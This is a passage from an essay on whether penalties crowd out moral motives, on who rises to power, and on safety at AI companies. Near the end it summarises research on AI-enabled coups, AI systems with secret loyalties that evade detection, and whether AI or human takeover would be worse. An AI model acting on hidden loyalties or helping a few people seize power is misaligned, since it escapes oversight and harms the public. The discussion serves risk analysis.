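None of these studies observed people who could secretly make a fortune by exposing strangers to a small chance of disaster. Nor were the participants company heads, who may differ from the general population because of how people reach such posts. A better study would recruit managers and engineers in technology companies who agreed in advance to unannounced tests over the next few years. The researchers would plant a harmless fault that looked dangerous and see who reported it. They would test each person several times, varying the bonus for releasing on time, the chance of discovery and whether a competitor was about to launch. This would reveal whether the people who are most careful when the bonus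 is small are still the most careful when it is large, which hardly any existing study can show. New York's police department has used a version of this method on its own officers since the 1990s, staging situations in which they could steal or abuse their position.

Such a study would need about 1,000 tests without a single failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a group of people fails less than three times in a thousand. There aren't 1,000 heads of leading AI companies, and testing the same ones repeatedly would soon teach them to expect the tests. The researchers also couldn't offer anybody a real fortune or endanger real strangers. For stakes like that, the only evidence is what people in charge of dangerous technologies have done, and the record is missing those who hid a danger most successfully.

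## Whether incentives weaken the moral motives they are added to

A penalty can fail if it makes people care less about the harm. If the penalty of 40 removed all of the AI company head's concern, m + pF would fall from 12 to 8, and the head would release for a gain of 10.

That head would have released without a penalty too, so the penalty has no effect. It does harm if the head is more conscientious, with an m of 10, and would have waited without it. If the penalty destroyed that concern, the sum would fall from 10 to 8 and the head would release because of the penalty. This requires m to fall by more than pF, which is 8 here. If outsiders would discover the result only one time in a hundred, pF is 0.4, and the conscientious head would release after losing slightly more than 4 percent of the original concern. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous where detection is poor, which is also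 where safety depends most on character.

### Blood, nuclear waste and late parents

The modern debate began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks paid many of them. He argued that payment discouraged giving and made the blood less safe, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. Few economists believed him. According to *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), there was little hard evidence at the time that unselfish motives had much effect on behaviour, and even less that payment undermined them.

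In 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the idea in Gothenburg by offering some students about $7 to take the health check for new blood donors. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment and 30 percent agreed with it. Payment had no significant effect among men.

Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had already found a large effect in Switzerland. In 1993, they surveyed 305 people living near a possible site for a nuclear waste store, and about 51 percent said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident several thousand dollars a year, acceptance fell to about 25 percent. A higher offer changed only one person's mind. The question was hypothetical, though. Some residents may also have taken the money as a sign that the store was dangerous, but few said so when the researchers asked.

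The best-known evidence on penalties is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine for arriving at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, or about $2.70, which was less than an hour of babysitting cost. Late arrivals in these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16, or from roughly one pick-up in 20 to one in 10. After the centres dropped the fine, the average was nearly 19. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

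The data are slightly less consistent than the published article suggests. A 1998 draft by Gneezy and Rustichini includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness hardly changed. The published article has only six, and Gneezy and Rustichini explain there that they left out two centres with incomplete records. With the seventh centre included, average lateness still nearly doubles, from 7.8 to 14.9. They also repeated the study in ten centres, and this time the economist Ariel Rubinstein could call the managers to check. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports the same result. Online surveys that describe the day-care case have not reproduced it, since respondents say a fine would make them more punctual. But people may not predict their own behaviour well.

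The reason the parents came later is less clear. The popular explanation is that the fine turned a duty to the teachers into a service that parents could buy, so m fell. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine told parents how lenient the centre was. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared losing the child's place. The fine gave parents reason to think that nothing worse would happen. If a parent had seen a 5 percent chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels, the fine reduced the expected penalty for being late from 50 shekels to 10. In that case pF fell, and m may not have changed. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents still knew that the centre was lenient.

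Data on individual families in the second study fit this explanation somewhat better. If fines destroy moral motives, the people with the strongest motives should change most, but lateness rose most in families that had already been late most often. This isn't decisive, because punctual families may have had less use for the extra time.

### How an incentive could weaken a motive

Economists had usually assumed that the effects of incentives and moral motives add together, as they do in m + pF when m is fixed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments that could test this assumption, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. The assumption often failed, usually because the incentive had weakened the motive. They proposed four mechanisms, which can overlap.

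One explanation is that people learn something unwelcome from an incentive about whoever introduced it, or about the task. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, German students acting as investors sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor asked for a certain amount back. Some investors could threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. Among these investors, those who asked for most of the gains got back 60 percent of what the trustee could have kept if they chose not to use the threat, and 22 percent if they used it. When investors asked for a fair share, the threat made no significant difference. Trustees seem to have resented greed backed by a fine more than the fine itself, though a greedy request also gave a selfish trustee more financial reason to pay the fine and return nothing.

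Incentives can also change what sort of situation people think they are in, as in the popular account of the Haifa parents. About half of the experiments fit this mechanism, more than any other. For example, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but a moderate payment made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that offering any money reduced willingness by 27 percent, though a large enough payment could outweigh this effect.

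People may also resist an incentive because they dislike being controlled. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, a person playing an employer could either trust a worker or impose a minimum level of output. Many workers produced less when the employer imposed the minimum. Very young children may react similarly. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but they helped 40 percent less often after the experimenters had rewarded them with toys. The Boston Fire Department may have met the same resistance in 2001, when it replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Firefighters claimed 6,432 sick days in one year and 13,431 in the next. But some of them may have begun to treat the fifteen days as an allowance to use up.

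The fourth mechanism is slower. People who live with incentives may learn to be more selfish. In one Swiss experiment, students played a public goods game under a scheme that rewarded contributions. After the scheme ended, they contributed 26 percent less than students who had never experienced it. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight experiments on pay in which voluntary effort could also stay lower after the incentives had gone. These experiments last a few hours at most, so they can't show whether tastes change for years. An incentive can also backfire without changing people's tastes. Bruers (2024), in *Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect*, describes a dozen models in which this happens among people rationally pursuing their own aims.

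### Small penalties and large ones

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two patterns of crowding out. Some of the motive may disappear as soon as there is any incentive, and more may disappear as the incentive grows. For the AI company, their formula becomes

m = m₀ × (1 − c − kF)

where m₀ is the head's concern without a penalty, c is the share lost to the mere existence of one, and k is the further share lost for each unit of F.

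Suppose m₀ is 4 and half of it disappears once there is a penalty of any size (c = 0.5, k = 0). With a detection rate of one in five, a penalty of 5 lowers the head's total restraint from 4 to 3, because the remaining moral motive contributes 2 and the expected penalty contributes 1. A penalty of 10 brings the total back to 4, and a penalty of 40 makes the head wait. Without crowding out, 30 would have been enough. The right response in this case is a larger penalty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes make the same point against Titmuss, comparing the policymaker to a doctor who finds that a drug is weaker than expected and may sensibly increase the dose.

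Raising the penalty can be a mistake if concern falls as the penalty grows. Each extra unit of F adds p to the sum and removes m₀k. With k = 0.01, that is a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04, so raising the penalty still helps. But if the detection rate is one in a hundred, the gain is only 0.01 and the loss is still 0.04. Raising the penalty to 100 would then reduce the sum from 4 to 1, and the penalty would have to reach 400 to bring the sum back to 4.

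When an incentive works, its effect on other motives can be easy to miss. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students contribute to a team project. Without a bonus, a selfish person would contribute 25 units, and the students contributed 37. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, a selfish person would contribute 50, and the students contributed 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the amount self-interest can't explain fell from 12 units to 3. An employer who looked only at output would have called the bonus a success without noticing how much the team now depended on it.

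### When incentives strengthen motives

About three in ten of the experiments in the review showed crowding in. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran one of them with rural Colombians, who played a game about sharing a forest. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than the amount that would have been best for each of them individually. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less, even after allowing for the fine's effect on that amount. A larger fine made hardly any difference, so the villagers probably treated the fine as a reminder of the common interest.

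In an earlier forest game by Cárdenas and colleagues, however, the benefit of a fine didn't last. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) reports that villagers who faced a fine took close to the ideal amount for two rounds, then moved towards taking what was best for themselves. By the last three rounds, they were giving up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as villagers who had talked the problem over without a fine. It is hard to predict what a new fine will do when similar games produce such different results.

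Outside the laboratory, the standard example of crowding in is Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which began in 2002 after a large publicity campaign. Within two weeks, people were using 94 percent fewer bags, but nobody knows how much the tax or the campaign would have achieved alone. A clearer example comes from Switzerland, where turnout fell significantly after the authorities abolished a negligible fine for not voting. Letting people vote by post had no effect on turnout, though it saved them much more trouble than the fine had caused. Voters seem to have cared less about the money than about what the fine implied about their duty.

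Penalties can also help decent people by restraining everybody else. In a Japanese experiment, students cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they faced no punishment themselves. This supports Brennan and Buchanan's view that rules for knaves also protect good people.

### Evidence that crowding out is uncommon

The experiments in the review can't show how often incentives crowd out moral motives in ordinary life, because nearly all of them put people in situations where they had a moral motive to lose. Later field trials on blood donation and vaccination have been much more favourable to incentives.

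Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that those offering rewards such as gift cards and T-shirts attracted about 15 to 20 percent more donors. More valuable rewards had a larger effect. The share of donors who weren't eligible to give didn't rise, which answers part of Titmuss's worry about safety. But many of the extra donors had moved from nearby drives that offered no reward. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that incentives often increase good deeds at a reasonable cost, but can draw people away from other good deeds.

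In Sweden in 2021, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered a random group of adults about $24 to get a Covid vaccine. Vaccination rose by 4.2 percentage points, from about 72 percent. To check for unintended harm, the researchers linked the trial to national vaccination records and surveyed participants. They reported in 2023 that the payment had not reduced people's uptake of later doses, their trust, their moral motivation or their belief that the vaccine was safe. These findings are direct evidence against crowding out, which the rise in vaccination alone is not, and the study was large enough to rule out even small effects. However, it tested only one small reward, for an act that also benefits the person who does it.

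In a field test published in 2022, Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce found little support for the idea that paying people for performance on work they enjoy, then stopping, leaves them less productive than if they had never received the pay. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a similar finding about programmers working on the Apache web server, who stayed motivated when they were paid. But crowding out appears in some field trials. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students raised less for charity when the researchers offered them a low payment than when they offered nothing, and more when the reward wasn't money.

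Reviews of the wider research disagree. A much-cited 2010 meta-analysis, mentioned in VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance*, found that pay harms performance on interesting tasks. Zuzana Irsova and colleagues pooled economics experiments, corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, and found that the average effect of financial incentives on performance was zero or tiny in the field and weak in the laboratory. Crowding out could explain some of that weakness, but so could rewards too small to matter.

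A separate review of 40 years of research, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, found that incentives predicted how much people produced, while enjoyment of the work better predicted its quality. Enjoyment also mattered less when pay depended directly on performance. The test engineer's bonus for speed could therefore reduce care both by drawing attention away from it, as Holmstrom and Milgrom showed, and by weakening the engineer's interest in doing the job well.

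Large fines usually deter the behavior they punish. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Some of their data came from Israel, where the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels at the time of the Haifa study, a hundred times the day-care fine. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

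### How much lost virtue enforcement can afford

Even if enforcement makes some people less honest, it may deter enough others to be worth having. The political philosopher Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, accepts Hume's maxim as long as good people stay good, because enforcement can then only increase the number who honour their contracts. He then models how demoralised people would have to become before relying on trust would work better.

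A simple version of the calculation uses 100 people, of whom 80 honour their contracts without enforcement. Suppose enforcement deters half of the other 20, so that 90 comply. If it also demoralises some of the 80, half of those will cheat, and compliance falls back to 80 only if 20 of them lose their scruples. In general, the share of honest people that enforcement can afford to demoralise is

q(1 − v) / (v(1 − q))

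where v is the share who are honest without enforcement and q is the share of everyone else that enforcement deters. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 25 percent. If q is larger than v, enforcement is better than trust even if it demoralises everybody. But if it deters only one dishonest person in a hundred, it does more harm than good once it demoralises one honest person in 400.

The experiments don't provide a reliable figure to compare with these thresholds. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's estimate for the sofa experiment, 27 percent, is close to the first threshold, but it measures how much willingness weakened, not how many people lost their scruples. The Swedish vaccination trial suggests that the figure can be close to zero. A regulator that catches most violations can probably ignore the problem, but one that catches almost none would need to be very sure that its rules don't offend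 the people who were already careful.

Rachel Kranton, an economist who reviewed Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, accepts that incentives often have surprising effects but thinks researchers have not worked out why they backfire. Kranton (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, argues that people with fixed motives could behave in these ways if an incentive gave them new information. The Haifa parents may have concluded that lateness caused the centre little trouble, and Irish shoppers may have learned that bags harm the environment. She recommends testing such simple explanations before concluding that incentives change what people want.

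Kranton also complains that Bowles gives lawmakers little practical guidance. He suggests a different notice for the Haifa centres. It would thank parents for considering the children and staff, offer 500 shekels for a perfect record and threaten a fine of 1,000, with the winners and offenders named at a holiday party. Kranton asks whether such parties are usual in Haifa and whether parents there would tolerate public shaming. The proposal would also be a poor test of moral language. Its fine is a hundred times the original one, so the money alone could explain it if parents started arriving on time.

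### Large penalties on companies

Crowding out seems most likely when an incentive is small, comes without an explanation, and replaces a moral motive that was the main reason for the behaviour. It is also more likely when whoever imposes the incentive seems greedy or distrustful. A large statutory penalty for hiding a dangerous test result has few of these features. The regulator doesn't keep the money, legislators can explain in the law why hiding the result is wrong, and executives already weigh money in most of their decisions. The rule also applies to every company, so an honest executive has little reason to take offence at it.

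A company may still treat a penalty as a price. In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, Migotti (2015) argues that the two are different even though both attach a cost to an act. Paying for parking entitles a driver to park, but paying a fine for dangerous driving doesn't entitle anyone to drive dangerously. Executives can forget this if the regulator publishes a schedule of modest fines and never takes any other action. A company that had feared losing its licence might then conclude, as the Haifa parents perhaps did, that a fine is the worst that can happen. A regulator can prevent this by making clear that paying the fine doesn't end the matter and that it can still order the company to stop.

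There is little direct evidence on organisations. After Norway began fining municipalities that were slow to find places for patients who were ready to leave hospital, hospital stays became longer. The fines were meant to shorten them, so an organisation can respond perversely too. But a municipality that pays for a delay gets a few more days of hospital care in return, so delaying is much closer to buying a service than hiding a danger is.

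The greater risk may be to the employees' motives. The two engineers could be conscientious people who would speak up without any rule, but a company afraid of a large penalty might monitor them closely and make them complete long checklists. They could come to resent the checks, or assume that anything missing from the list is somebody else's problem. Letting them help write the checks might avoid this. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty for not contributing to a common project had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when the students had voted for it. The students may have contributed more simply because the vote led them to expect that others would contribute, so the engineers would probably also need to see that their managers accepted the checks.

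## Who gains power and what power does to them

When a few people control a dangerous technology, its safety depends on their character rather than the average person's, and those few aren't a random sample of the population. Selection means that a post, its pay and its powers attract and promote some kinds of people over others. Suppose one person in ten is a knave, and knaves are three times as likely as others to get a first management job. A quarter of new managers will then be knaves. If two later promotions favour them just as strongly, the share rises to half and then to three-quarters. If all three steps instead favour everyone else by the same factor, only about one in 240 people at the top will be a knave.

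### Who wants to work for the government

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) tested whether dishonest students are more likely to want government jobs. In Bangalore, India, 669 final-year students each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results. About 34 percent reported a total so high that an honest person would reach it only about one time in a hundred. Students with totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those below it. Students who kept more money for themselves when they could give it to charity were also more likely to want one.

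The effect is small. If half of all students wanted government jobs, those with high totals would make up about 53 percent of the applicants instead of 50. But the test does seem to reflect how people behave at work. Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance had been checked in surprise visits over two years. Nurses with totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent. Answers to direct questions about bribery and getting ahead didn't predict absence.

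In Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, selection works the other way. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had 862 students of law, economics and political science guess the result of a die roll, see the roll, and only then report what they had guessed. Each student did this 40 times and earned about 33 cents for every correct guess. An honest student is right one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

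cheat rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses out of 40 would have a cheat rate of 6/5 × (1/2 − 1/6), or 40 percent. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest.

Pay seems to explain part of the difference between the two countries. Danish graduates typically start on about $833 a month more in the private sector, so people who care most about money go there, and they also cheat more. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which sector they would choose at different pay levels. As public pay rose, the group choosing the public sector became less honest on average. Once public pay was about $1,700 a month above private pay, that group cheated more than the group choosing the private sector. These choices were hypothetical, although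 the students' stated preferences predicted the jobs of the 155 who had graduated by 2017.

### Ambitious people who also care

Offering better career prospects doesn't always attract worse people. When Zambia's government recruited health workers for 167 rural communities in 2010, officials worried that offering a civil service career would put off those who wanted to help their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) by randomly assigning each of the 48 districts one of two recruitment posters, which invited people either to boost their careers or to serve their communities. Everyone hired then received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

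The career poster attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average but more able. The selection panels chose mostly on ability, and the people they hired were just as public-spirited as those hired through the other poster. The career-poster hires made 29 percent more household visits than the other group and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter.

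Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what able people could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job's pay and prospects are worth 4, and the most public-spirited people value serving the community at 6. The ablest applicants could earn just under 10 in another job, so they apply only if they value service at nearly 6. If a career ladder raises the value of pay and prospects to 6, the job can attract people who could earn just under 12 elsewhere, but they must still value service at nearly 6. The ladder also attracts less able people who care little about service, but a panel that hires on ability turns them down.

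This is less reassuring about the head of an AI company. The mechanism works because able people give something up by taking the job, but the head of a leading developer might not earn as much anywhere else, so someone with no concern for others would want the post too. Cutting the pay would put off people who want money, but not those who want power. In addition, the Zambian study measured effort and health, which are weak evidence of whether the same workers would have hidden a danger.

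Incentives therefore affect who applies for a job as well as what people do in it. Over several years, a bonus tied to the release date may attract candidates with a lower m, and a board that looks only at how the bonus affects the current head won't notice. The size of this effect is hard to predict. Ashraf and colleagues cite one study in which higher salaries attracted better-qualified civil servants who were no less public-spirited, and another in which the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to a charity.

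### Are bankers dishonest?

An industry can become dishonest because dishonest people choose it or because the work changes them. The Danish students who cheated most were especially keen on jobs in finance, which suggests selection. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, found evidence that the work influences people. They had 200 bankers toss coins in private and report the results, knowing that they could earn more by lying. Beforehand, some bankers answered questions about their jobs and others about their leisure. Those asked about their jobs lied more than those asked about leisure, who were no more dishonest than people from other industries. Questions about work didn't make people from other industries lie more.

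The finding didn't hold up elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same experiment with 1,282 people in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia Pacific region, 768 of them bankers, and found that thinking about work had no significant effect on dishonesty. But they had approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed away. Rahwan and colleagues also suspect that only banks with a sound culture took part.

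So banking in general doesn't seem to make people dishonest, but some banks might, and those are the ones least likely to let researchers in. A study of safety culture that relied on AI companies to volunteer would have the same problem.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Selection can't explain bad behaviour by leaders whom an experimenter has chosen at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues put people in charge of small groups and let them decide everybody's pay. A leader could benefit the whole group, or choose an option that reduced the group's total earnings but increased the leader's own. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to decide.

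The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty started out less corrupt, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

Power can make behaviour worse without changing anyone's character, because it raises the gain from a shortcut and lowers the chance of being caught. An engineer who was always careful may cut corners as head of the company, but would have done the same earlier with as much to gain and as little risk. This could explain the result of the first experiment, since leaders with more freedom had more ways to take money. The effect of power on the honest leaders over time is better evidence that power changes people, but they may also have learned that nothing happened to leaders who took more.

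An experiment by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, published in 2012, better fits the idea that power reveals character. Feeling powerful made people more selfish if being a moral person mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. These experiments involve small sums and last an hour or two, so they are weak evidence of what ten years at the top of a company does to a person. Studies of real leaders can show that powerful people reason or behave differently from others, but not whether power made them that way or such people were more likely to seek it. An experiment could separate the two by giving people power at random, taking it away, and then measuring how generous they were. If former leaders shared less than people who had never led, power would have changed them.

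If power mostly reveals character, a company's board should look for a head who has already had real discretion and used it well. If power changes people, even a well-chosen head may begin to misuse it after some years, which is a reason for fixed terms. Limiting what the head can decide alone helps in both cases.

### Malevolent leaders

A leader can have worse traits than selfishness. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, discuss people who are highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. They argue that dictators with such traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, that malevolent people often rise to power, and that advanced technology could let them do lasting harm to humanity. A sadist's m is negative because the harm is part of the attraction, so a penalty just large enough to stop a knave won't stop a sadist.

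A weakness of the historical argument is that if we start with dictators who committed atrocities, we will probably find signs of cruelty in all of them. To show that personality made the difference, we would also need to look at cruel leaders who did little damage and fairly ordinary ones who did a great deal. Precautions are still justified even if malevolence doesn't explain most catastrophes, provided that malevolent leaders are considerably more dangerous than others and reasonable measures can keep them out of power.

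Althaus and Baumann suggest developing better measures of these traits. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for powerful posts are malevolent, and a test detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990. Of the 108 people flagged, 99 would not be malevolent, so the result would be a very poor basis for accusing anyone. Yet choosing only from the 892 who pass would cut the risk of appointing a malevolent candidate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. For a post with plenty of good candidates, that could justify unfairly excluding some of them.

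Such a test would be difficult to build, because candidates could fake their answers, as they can on honesty questionnaires. Hanna and Wang's results suggest that a task with a disguised purpose works better than direct questions, but candidates would have to remain unaware of the purpose. A test also wouldn't stop somebody who founds a company instead of applying to run one. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates the problem as potentially among the best to work on, but it knows of fewer good opportunities to do so than in its top priorities.

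### When leaders no longer need other people

Today even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could do this work instead if they surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt a coup this way, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

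"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, whereas human staff would also feel bound by the law or by conscience. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that they seem to serve a government while serving whoever built them. A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, leaving everyone else unable to respond.

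The need for many people's cooperation is a strong check on a plot when any one of them can stop it. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers and officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is only about 1 percent. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, it rises to 64 percent. This is the reverse of the problem with many developers, where each extra one added to the risk of disaster. Real conspirators would do better than 1 percent even without AI, since they choose loyal accomplices and tell them little, but replacing people with machines would still help them a great deal.

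The same change could weaken checks inside an AI company. The two engineers in the running case can object because the company needed people to run its tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September 2026. People still direct and review such work, but a company that needs fewer employees has fewer people who might notice a danger and refuse to take part.

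Davidson and colleagues want developers to check AI systems for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. A system that refused illegal orders could replace some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide now. But the leaders who might misuse a system may also control how it is trained, so someone they don't control would have to check the result.

### Would rule by AI be better or worse?

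If AI systems can ever refuse their owners' orders, it matters whether their values are better than their owners'. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson suggests that a person who used AI to seize the world might be worse than an AI that seized it. He expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, partly because current models are nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people. He adds that this could change as developers devote a larger share of training to economically useful work and less to making systems helpful, honest and harmless.

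One objection in the online discussion of the note is that we know much less about the values of future AI than about those of people, so seizing power would be a sign of worse values in an AI system than in a person. Suppose we score values on a scale where people average 0 and AI systems average 1, and both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for AI. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that seized power would then have worse values than the people who did, even though AI systems have better values on average. If the standard deviation were 1 for both, the AI systems that seized power would average about −2.3, slightly better than the people. The comparison therefore depends on how uncertain we are about AI values, and nobody has a good way to measure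 that uncertainty.

Davidson's starting point is also generous to humans, because the people who get close to absolute power aren't randomly selected. But even a cruel human ruler needs a planet humans can live on, and an AI system might not. A commenter on the forum LessWrong recalls that several people there had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The commenter also notes that Davidson's title says only that human takeover "might" be worse.

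In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about a milder possibility, that people might choose to let AI make important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human "agency and control".

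Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, and Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

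All of these men say that humans should stay in charge. That is easy to say, and someone who wanted power for himself would say it too. Human control could also mean control by the handful of people who run the AI companies. Democratic oversight would limit them as well as their machines, but only if people outside the companies can find out what they are doing and stop it.

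## What happened with earlier dangerous technologies

Researchers can't run experiments with real nuclear weapons, so evidence about the highest stakes has to come from history. The evidence from eight well-known cases involving nuclear, biological and aviation technology is mixed. In some, one person's judgement may have prevented a disaster, while in others conscientious people saw a danger and changed nothing. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often character or incentives work, but they give some idea of what each depends on.

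### Two officers with minutes to decide

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has pieced together what probably happened next. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine with searchlights on, firing their cannons. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached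 the officer in charge of the torpedo.

This version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who was commanding another submarine. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and didn't mention his own part in it. Vadim Orlov, who was on board but not on the tower, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive has translated. He said Savitsky shouted "We will die but we will sink them all", then controlled his anger and surfaced after consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer. Popular retellings include a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refuses, but neither Ketov nor Orlov described one.

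Without Arkhipov, Savitsky might well have dived and fired, though he might also have calmed down by himself, or another officer might have objected. The blocked stairway was pure luck. Savitsky was ready to die for his navy, so selfishness had little to do with the danger. Arkhipov's advantage was that he judged the situation correctly and had enough standing for the captain to listen.

Stanislav Petrov's decision also depended on judgement. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* describes him as the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov thought the alarm was false because he expected a real attack to involve far more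 than five missiles, he doubted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Petrov probably gets too much credit when people call him the man who saved the world. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet plans also called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so the General Staff would probably have done no more than prepare its forces. Still, Petrov couldn't be sure what his superiors would do, and it took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment.

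If Petrov and the three levels above him would each independently have caught nine false alarms in ten, only one in 10,000 would have got past all four. The real risk was higher, because all four relied partly on the same satellites and the higher levels might have deferred to Petrov. But B-59 had no comparable series of checks, so Arkhipov probably made more difference than Petrov did, although the evidence about what he did is weaker.

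### The scientists who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He came to doubt that it could. *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, quotes an interview in which he says he was "very unhappy" but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that they had given up on the bomb long before, and he resigned. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

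Leaving the Manhattan Project was unpleasant for Joseph Rotblat. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes a thick security dossier containing accusations that he was a spy, and a train journey on which his belongings disappeared. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family.

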